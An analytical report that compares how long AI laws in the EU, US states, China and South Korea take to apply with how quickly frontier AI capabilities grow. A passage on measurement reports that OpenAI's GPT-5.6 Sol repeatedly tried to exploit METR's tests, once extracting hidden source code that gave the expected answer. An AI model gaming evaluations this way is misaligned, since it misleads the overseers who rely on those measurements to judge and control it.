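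Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called South Korea's approach a model for other countries because the first year concentrated on guidance instead of punishment, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has an interest in mild enforcement, but the argument has some merit. Officials can learn from companies' questions about real products which definitions fail, and a consultation on a draft may miss those failures. During that period, however, people harmed by an unlawful system get little help from the regulator.

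Korean experts disagree about how to fix the law. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants parliament or the government to put the criteria for high-impact AI into binding law, so that companies can predict whether they are covered. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, sees gaps in the rules on liability and compensation for harm caused by AI agents, but wants officials to assess the economic and social effects of any new duty before legislating. Either step would probably take longer than revising a guideline, and companies would have to work with the current definitions in the meantime.

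## What lengthens and shortens the delay across the cases

The table brings together the main measures from the case studies. Delays are in months, rounded, and a dash means that no figure exists.

| Measure | Adoption | First scheduled application | Actual or current application | Power to penalise | Scheduled delay | Slippage | Enforcement gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
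| EU: first eight bans | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 8 | 0 | 6 | In force |
| EU: general-purpose models, new | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | 14 | 0 | 12 | In force |
| EU: general-purpose models, older | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2027 | 38 | 0 | 0 | Unfinished |
| EU: content marking, new systems | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 26 | 0 | 0 | In force |
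| EU: content marking, older systems | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 26 | 4 | 0 | In force |
| EU: high-risk, listed uses | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | 2 Dec 2027 | 26 | 16 | 0 | Unfinished |
| EU: high-risk, regulated products | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 2 Aug 2028 | 38 | 12 | 0 | Unfinished |
| EU: ban on AI-made intimate images | 8 Jul 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | In force |
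| US: survey of frontier developers | 30 Oct 2023 | 26 Jan 2024 | 26 Jan 2024 | 26 Jan 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Ended, order revoked |
| US: quarterly training reports | None | – | – | – | – | – | – | Abandoned |
| US: AI Diffusion Rule | 15 Jan 2025 | 15 May 2025 | On paper only | Never used | 4 | – | – | Abandoned, mostly repealed |
| US: remote access to chips | 19 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | In force |
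| Colorado: AI Act and replacement | 17 May 2024 | 1 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 20½ | 11 | 0 | Unfinished, narrower |
| California: SB 53 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | In force |
| California: automated decisions | 23 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Unfinished |
| California: AB 2839 | 17 Sep 2024 | 17 Sep 2024 | 17 Sep 2024 | 17 Sep 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Void |
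| California: AB 2013 | Sep 2024 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 15 | 0 | 0 | In force |
| China: deep synthesis | 11 Dec 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 10 Jan 2023 | 10 Jan 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | In force |
| China: generative AI | 13 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | In force |
| China: labelling | 14 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 6 | 0 | 0 | In force |
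| China: AI companions | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | In force |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 21 Jan 2025 | 22 Jan 2026 | 22 Jan 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 at the earliest | 12 | 0 | At least 12 | In force, most fines suspended |

The cases are few and were chosen for their prominence, so they cannot show how long AI rules usually take. The median total delay of the 21 adopted measures is 15 months if the Diffusion Rule counts as never enforced. But seven of the rows come from the original AI Act, and counting that law only once lowers the median to five months.

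### Seven causes of delay

| Cause | Where it occurred | Months added |
|---|---|---|
| Planned preparation time | Most rules | 1 to 38 |
| Missing supporting documents and authorities | EU high-risk rules | 16 for listed uses, 12 for products |
| Reopened politics | Colorado | 11 |
| Agency procedure | California's automated-decision rules, US training reports | 59 before adoption in California; the US rule was never finished |
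| Courts | AB 2839, Colorado | No new date for AB 2839; none so far in Colorado |
| Revocation or a decision not to enforce | The survey, training reports and Diffusion Rule | No new date |
| Penalties that start later than duties | EU bans, EU general-purpose models, South Korea | 6, 12 and at least 12 |

In most cases, planned preparation time accounts for most of the delay. The four extra months for older content-generating systems in the EU also count as preparation time, because legislators granted them to let companies adapt.

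EU legislators blamed the delay to the high-risk rules on late standards, late guidance and missing national authorities. They moved each date once, for all these reasons, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 16 months were due to late standards alone. Business lobbying may also have contributed. Colorado's 11-month delay is easier to explain because legislators postponed the law while they renegotiated its content.

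Agency procedure mostly happens before a rule is adopted, so it barely affects the delays in the main table. In California, it took almost five years, counting from the vote that ordered the rules. At the federal level, it helped prevent a rule altogether, because the Commerce Department needed more time than the administration had left.

Court challenges have stopped one of these laws but not others. A Minnesota case suggests that a challenger's timing matters. The state banned AI "nudification" technology from 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the law was signed, and asked for emergency relief two days later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. By contrast, Christopher Kohls sued California on the day the governor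 signed AB 2839 and won an injunction 15 days later. The cases also differ in subject, since Kohls was defending political parody.

In Colorado, the suspension of enforcement has not lengthened the delay so far, because legislators moved the date anyway. Bloomberg Law reported that the April order shields alleged violations from penalties until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. If that protection extends to the replacement law, some companies could have duties from January 2027 but face no penalties until later.

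### Do rules that need later documents take longer?

In this set, rules that depended on further documents generally took longer to become enforceable. Legislators planned such documents for all eight rules with a total delay of more than 15 months. These were standards for high-risk systems, codes for general-purpose models and content marking, a decree in South Korea and the attorney general's rules in Colorado. Of the 12 rules that took 15 months or less, only China's companion rule clearly depended on details that officials had yet to settle.

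California's automated-decision rules also support the explanation, although they appear among the faster measures. They are the supporting document for a law that voters approved in 2020, and the delay measured from that vote is 74 months, the longest of any case.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Six of the eight slow rules come from the AI Act, so they may be slow because of how the EU legislates. Broad laws also tend to need more documents and more preparation by companies, and these effects can't be separated using the table.

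Missing documents also do not always cause delays. The duties for general-purpose models started on time although the code of practice was two months late and no standard existed. Few companies had to comply, and the AI Office could discuss problems with them directly. Standards also fell behind for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products. According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), a draft amendment gave the standards organisations two more months, until 31 October and 31 December 2026. It left the law's own dates unchanged.

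### Are rules that cover few firms faster?

Within a single jurisdiction, rules that cover fewer companies usually take effect sooner. California gave the few developers covered by SB 53 three months to comply, but gave 15 months to the much larger group covered by AB 2013. In the EU, the duties for new general-purpose models applied after 14 months, compared with 42 months for hiring software.

The number of firms a rule covers doesn't explain the differences between jurisdictions. China's generative AI rule applied after about a month and now covers more than a thousand registered services, while the EU needed 26 months before it could fine a handful of leading developers. AB 2839 covered anyone who distributed an election deepfake and applied immediately. How the legislature works and how urgent it considers the problem seem to matter more.

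### Do long lead-ins invite postponement?

Legislators have postponed four of the six rules with a scheduled delay of 20 months or more, and none of the 15 with a shorter delay. (The new administration abandoned one of those 15, the Diffusion Rule, rather than postponing it.) The evidence linking long delays to postponement is weaker than these counts suggest, because three of the four postponements came from a single law, the Digital Omnibus. The fourth came from Colorado.

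A long lead-in gives legislators time to postpone a rule, which partly explains the link between long lead-ins and postponement. The Omnibus took almost eight months from proposal to signature, even under urgent procedures, so a European rule that applied within six months would have been in force before legislators could postpone it in the same way. A long lead-in also leaves time for elections, economic shocks and lobbying. But complicated laws get long lead-ins because they are hard to implement, and that difficulty can also cause the postponement.

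Several other EU laws fit the pattern. Legislators signed and then postponed the three below, again counted in months from signature.

| EU law | Signature | First date | New date | Scheduled delay | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 5 April 2017 | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 38 | 12 |
| Sustainability reporting, second group of companies | 14 December 2022 | Financial years from 1 January 2025 | Financial years from 1 January 2027 | 25 | 24 |
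| Deforestation, large and medium firms | 31 May 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2026 | 19 | 24 |

The immediate reasons for delay differed. Legislators postponed the medical devices law because of the pandemic in April 2020, a month before it was due to apply. With a two-year lead-in, the law would already have applied, although hospitals and manufacturers might then have asked for relief. In 2023, legislators gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, partly because there were too few notified bodies to certify the devices. The AI Act's rules for regulated products also depend on notified bodies.

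The sustainability law requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. Legislators postponed it for the second group of companies in April 2025, after the first financial year had begun but before any of them had to publish a report. They then narrowed the law so that most of the companies no longer had to report.

Legislators have twice postponed the deforestation law, which requires firms to prove that goods such as palm oil do not come from recently cleared land. The European Parliament's *Deforestation law* says the second postponement was meant to allow time to improve the IT system through which firms file their statements. E&E News' *EU to delay anti-deforestation law again* describes it as part of a wider trend of weakening environmental laws under pressure from business, trading partners and far-right lawmakers. As of late October, the law was still due to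 apply on 30 December 2026, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

On 26 November 2026, the Parliament also approved a deal to defer several duties on methane emissions from oil, gas and coal, according to Votemap's *Deferral of obligations under the Methane Emissions Regulation*.

These examples show that delays are not unique to AI laws, but they cannot show how often a long lead-in ends in postponement, because legislators postponed all of these laws. By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation was signed on 27 April 2016 and applied on schedule 25 months later, on 25 May 2018. A long lead-in gives opponents a chance to seek postponement, and whether they succeed depends on politics and on how ready companies and regulators are.

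### Ways to shorten the delay

A legislature can shorten the delay by writing duties that companies can follow from the text alone. SB 53 applied after three months and the EU's ban on AI-made intimate images after five. However, such duties tend to be modest or vague. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, and the EU ban does not define adequate safeguards. This approach works better for requiring companies to publish a document or stop a narrow practice than for requiring them to make a medical device accurate.

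Another option is to start with the largest firms, which can best afford to prepare. The EU's sustainability law did this, and the largest listed companies had to report on the 2024 financial year. When legislators postponed the law in 2025, they did not change that group's starting date. The deforestation law also gives large firms an earlier date than small ones, but opposition grew before either date arrived, and legislators postponed both. Starting with large firms seems to protect a duty from postponement only if it applies to them early enough. Firm size is also an imperfect guide to risk in AI, since a small vendor's hiring software can reject thousands of applicants.

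Interim codes of practice can fill the gap until standards are finished. The code for general-purpose models came about 13 months after the signing of the AI Act, while the first harmonised standard gained legal effect only after 28 months. The preamble to the Omnibus lists codes of practice among the tools that could also support the high-risk rules. But a code for hospitals, banks and employers would probably take longer than the one for model developers, because it would involve many more participants.

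Legislators must also choose between fixed and conditional dates. The final Omnibus replaced the Commission's readiness-linked mechanism with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This ruled out an earlier start but may have made no difference in practice. If the remaining standards move at the pace of the first one, the last will gain legal effect between mid-August and mid-September 2027. If the Commission had waited for that last standard before declaring companies ready, the notice periods would have run past the backstop dates, and the rules would have applied on the same days as they will now. Conditional dates would have made the rules apply sooner only if the standards had arrived earlier or the Commission had accepted guidance in their place. Without a backstop, conditional dates would have allowed an indefinite delay.

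Once a law is in force, regulators can keep it current if they have the power to update its annexes. The AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to add uses to the high-risk list and change the computing threshold for the most advanced models without a new law. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Drafting and consultation take additional time, but the full Act took 38 months to negotiate. California left such changes to its legislature, so a change to SB 53 that officials recommend in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest.

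The Commission cannot use these powers to change the application dates, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke them at any time. The powers can also weaken a law, since the Omnibus requires the Commission to use a delegated act to lift duties that product laws already cover.

None of these remedies replaces a working regulator. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. The consensus was that whether AI regulation stays effective over time depends mainly on implementation and enforcement, and less on its technical details or scope. The panel was small, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second, and the survey measured opinion, not results. Still, the late appointment of national authorities under the AI Act fits this conclusion.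 An early deadline for setting up regulators helps only if governments meet it.

### When more time improves a rule

A delay can produce a better rule if someone uses the time to finish a specific task. Suppose a law on hiring software would prevent 100 wrongful rejections a month if it applied now, and 120 if it applied 16 months later with good standards. Waiting would allow 1,600 wrongful rejections that the earlier law would have prevented. The later law would then prevent 20 more each month, so it would take 80 months to make up the difference. If the technology changed enough to require a new law before then, the delay would have led to more wrongful rejections overall.

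If companies could not work out how to comply without the standards, the law would prevent only 20 wrongful rejections a month at first. Waiting for the standards would allow 320 wrongful rejections that the early version would have prevented. The later version would then prevent 100 more each month than the early one, which would make up the loss in just over three months. Both calculations leave out companies' costs and assume that the early version would never improve. If legislators could start the law now and add the standards when ready, waiting would have no advantage for applicants in either case. Its main benefit would be to spare companies from doing the compliance work twice.

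The argument for delaying a duty is therefore strongest when the duty is nearly useless without a missing document, such as a standard, and a mistake would be expensive to undo. For example, a manufacturer that redesigns a medical device based on a guess about the standard may have to redesign it again. The argument is weaker for duties that companies can do badly at first and improve later, such as telling applicants that software assessed them.

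Companies may also start to change before a law applies. The European Commission found in its review of the deforestation law that the law had already made supply chains more transparent, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. The Commission was assessing its own policy, but the claim is plausible because large buyers often ask their suppliers for information well before a deadline.

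Repeated postponement weakens that effect, because a company that has seen two deadlines move has good reason to doubt the third. Companies that prepared on time have also paid for work that their slower competitors could put off. Trellis' *Europe anti-deforestation law delayed* reported that dozens of major companies opposed the latest delay to the deforestation law, and warned that firms would spend the extra year preparing under changing rules.

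Delay also tends to fail when legislators reopen the content of the law along with the date. Postponements are usually justified as giving time to comply with the same duties, but Colorado's ended with the loss of the law's central duty, and the EU's sustainability law now covers far fewer companies. Those who thought the original laws excessive may regard these changes as improvements.

Delaying a law without changing it still helps little if the extra time goes to the wrong problem. Vera Lúcia Raposo makes this objection to the Omnibus in Verfassungsblog. With each postponement, legislators could reduce this risk by publishing a list of what is missing, who must supply it and by when. The Omnibus sets deadlines for some of the Commission's guidance but not for the standards.

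A grace period on penalties is often a better compromise than a postponement. The duty stays in force, so careful companies keep their advantage and officials can learn from real cases. South Korea's AI law has worked this way in its first year. For the second delay to the EU's deforestation rules, the Commission proposed a grace period for large and medium firms, but the Parliament and the Council replaced it with a full year's postponement, according to Linklaters' *EU changes to Deforestation Regulation reach the finish line*. A grace period still leaves people with little protection against companies that ignore the law, and without a firm end date it can last as long as a postponement.

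## How often frontier capabilities jump

How often frontier models make a significant jump depends on how large a gain counts as a jump and on what the test measures. For example, the research nonprofit METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, could handle software tasks more than twice as long as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could. But on an index that combines many tests, Opus 4.6 scored slightly below a model that OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, so by that measure it did not advance the frontier.

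### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

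log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, or about three and a half hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at about 43 minutes. On a curve through those two points, GPT-5 has a 64% chance of completing a task half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance of completing one twice as long.

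GPT-5's horizon of three and a half hours refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around an earlier estimate of its horizon (2 hours 17 minutes), GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

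### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR has revised its estimate of the frontier time horizon's doubling time as models have improved and the set of tasks has changed.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
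| November 2026, with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January version gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, as the old tasks had, so the shorter figures reflect faster growth among recent models. Those shorter figures also rest on fewer models. METR puts the 95% confidence interval for the 131-day estimate at 107 to 161 days.

The latest figure, about 110 days, comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and falls just inside the January interval. It supports the finding that growth since 2023 has been much faster than the seven-month trend, but the two numbers alone do not establish that growth accelerated further during 2026.

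How often capabilities jump depends on the size of the jump being counted as well as the rate of progress. A tenfold increase, such as from one hour to ten, takes about 12 months at the November rate and 23 months at the original one.

In the same update, models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and when they rated philosophical arguments, they fell short of human performance (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, which works best when software can check the answer. A doubling time for coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how soon models will be able to choose a good research question.

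Growth rates outside software vary too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months.

### Why single models are hard to compare

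The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), stressed that the time horizon "is not precise". At the time, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, with an even wider interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimates for the two models imply that the horizon more than doubled in the 73 days between their releases, but the intervals overlap, so the true increase could have been much smaller or larger. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March already thought this forecast was much too conservative.

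The intervals are wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update, which used longer tasks, was partly a response to that limit.

### Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale to avoid depending on one set of tasks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike an hour of human work, a point has no meaning outside the scale, but five points are a quarter of the gap between those two models.

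The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini on 12 September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The median gap between these releases is 52 days.

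Most of those records are too small to count as jumps. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 spans more than six points. Of the 12 successive gains, only the first, from o1-mini to o1, is large enough that the two models' intervals do not overlap. Frequent releases also shorten the median gap between records even when progress is no faster, because a company that releases two small improvements instead of one large one sets two records.

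A stricter count starts from o1 and waits until some model has gained at least five points, then starts again from that model.

| Starting model | First model at least five points higher | Gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 17 December 2024 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7.3 | 233 days |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.1 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 6.6 | 133 days |
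| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None by 13 August 2026 | – | At least 112 days |

The last two completed intervals are close to the 130 days that a steady gain of 14 points a year would imply. They are similar partly by luck, because GPT-5.2 Pro passed its threshold by only 0.07 points. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, the intervals would have been 182 and 77 days. A threshold of three points gives five intervals between 49 and 174 days, with a median of 84.

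The next jump after GPT-5.5 Pro requires a score of about 166.7, which Epoch's trend line, projected forward, passes around 10 October 2026. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index by November, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so the fourth interval may already have ended.

The index also leans towards subjects in which progress has been fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found that three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, rose two to three times as fast with reasoning models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it has just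 a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

### How long a hard test lasts

Progress can also be measured by how long a test stays difficult. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

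The test therefore lasted about 14 months. The two scores do not come from exactly the same questions because of the revision, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

The 14-month interval is much longer than those from the other measures because it covers several smaller jumps. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about fifteenfold, and an index that rises 14 points a year gains about 16 points, enough for three five-point jumps.

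The result also depends on how hard the designers made the test. The same progress would have saturated it sooner if the best model had scored 50% at launch, and later if it had included more problems beyond current mathematics. Saturation is also a late marker, because a mathematician might have found models useful for research when they could solve half of the problems, months before the score approached 100%.

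### Choice of tasks and human times

In its January revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the change in tasks.

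The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate because it has no valid measurement. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for new models. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for these weaknesses. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

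The two results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. Such an error does change the date when models reach a given horizon, by about five months for a factor of 2.3 and a doubling time of 131 days. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them quickly, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would be faster than the estimates suggest.

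Developers may also train their models on similar work. The pseudonymous author shash42 argues in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that companies target cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which made up most of the relevant range. That range then contained only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Companies have commercial reasons to improve their models at such tasks. The gains are real but may not carry over to other work.

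Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) could not settle on a firm horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

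### Are all doublings equal?

In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' successes and failures, and then looked at how difficulty varies with human time.

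Tasks get hardly any harder as their length rises from two to 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty increases fairly steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about four times, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roughly three of those doublings fall within the flat range, so they represent less progress than they appear to on the chart.

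Nguyen and Fithian say their reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth, and their estimates for the strongest models nearly match METR's. They also scored each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its units, minutes and hours, are misleading. Nobody yet knows whether the relationship between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

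### Test scores and real work

A model can improve faster on tests than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on the ECI and METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. The forecast 80% time horizon for 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

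The slower growth matters more here than the gap in level, because it would lengthen the time between jumps. But it was measured over only four months at one company. Naam also converts ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Some of the employees' requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower the internal figures.

In November, Hong found a similar gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. None of six models, including the two that ranked highest on the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on tasks from its daily work. Together, these results suggest that a benchmark jump marks the earliest date a practical ability might appear, and that businesses may have to wait longer for it.

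### Models that the public has not seen

These intervals cover only public models, and developers have a model for some time before they release it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was published 13 days before the release date in Epoch's table. Some models stay internal for longer. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones.

A growing delay between finishing models and releasing them would lengthen the intervals between public jumps, whereas a constant delay would only make every public date late. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every four months and holds the first back for two months, the second for four and the third for six. The public would see a jump every six months, and the actual pace would be 50% faster than it appeared.

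Progress inside a company may also be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On Anthropic's own capability index, progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

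Epoch's public table does not settle whether progress has sped up. The top score rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But no model had beaten Fable 5 by 13 August, and including the weeks up to that date lowers the later rate to 14.4 points a year.

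## Regulatory delays compared with capability intervals

One way to compare a legal delay with AI progress is to count how often the frontier time horizon doubles while the delay lasts:

doublings = delay ÷ doubling time

growth in the time horizon = 2^doublings

California's SB 53 began to apply 94 days, or 3.1 months, after Governor Newsom signed it. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks the best AI system can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double 0.86 times during California's delay, growing 1.8-fold. The EU postponed its rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by 16 months, enough time for 4.4 doublings, or 22-fold growth. If the best system could complete one-hour tasks at the start of that postponement, the best system at the end could complete 22-hour tasks.

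### Growth during each delay

The table shows the same calculation for the total delay of nine measures, and repeats it with a slower doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate. The last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of the best public model on the first and last day of each delay, based on data from Epoch AI. A dash means the delay has not ended.

| Measure | Delay in months | Growth if horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Best ECI score, first and last day |
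|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI | 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 126, 126 |
| California: SB 53 | 3 | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 150, 155 |
| China: AI companions | 3 | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 159, 162 |
| EU: ban on AI-made intimate images | 5 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 162, at least 166 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | At least 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold | 143, – |
| EU: general-purpose models, new | 26 | 150-fold | 13-fold | 129, 162 |
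| Colorado: AI Act and replacement | 31½ | 430-fold | 23-fold | 129, – |
| EU: high-risk, listed uses | 42 | 3,300-fold | 64-fold | 129, – |
| EU: high-risk, regulated products | 50 | 15,000-fold | 140-fold | 129, – |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference for a three-month delay, but over 42 months the faster rate gives about 50 times as much growth as the slower one. The large numbers near the bottom are therefore only as reliable as the assumed rate. An error of 10% either way, which is more than ErnestScribbler found in any reanalysis, would change the 22-fold growth during the EU's postponement to between 16-fold and 31-fold.

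For past periods, measured scores are safer to use than the formula. They rise less regularly than the formula implies, so even a short delay can include a noticeable jump. No model beat GPT-4 during the 33 days before China's generative AI rule took effect. During the 94 days before SB 53 took effect, three models set records and the top score rose by five points, compared with fewer than four at the average pace.

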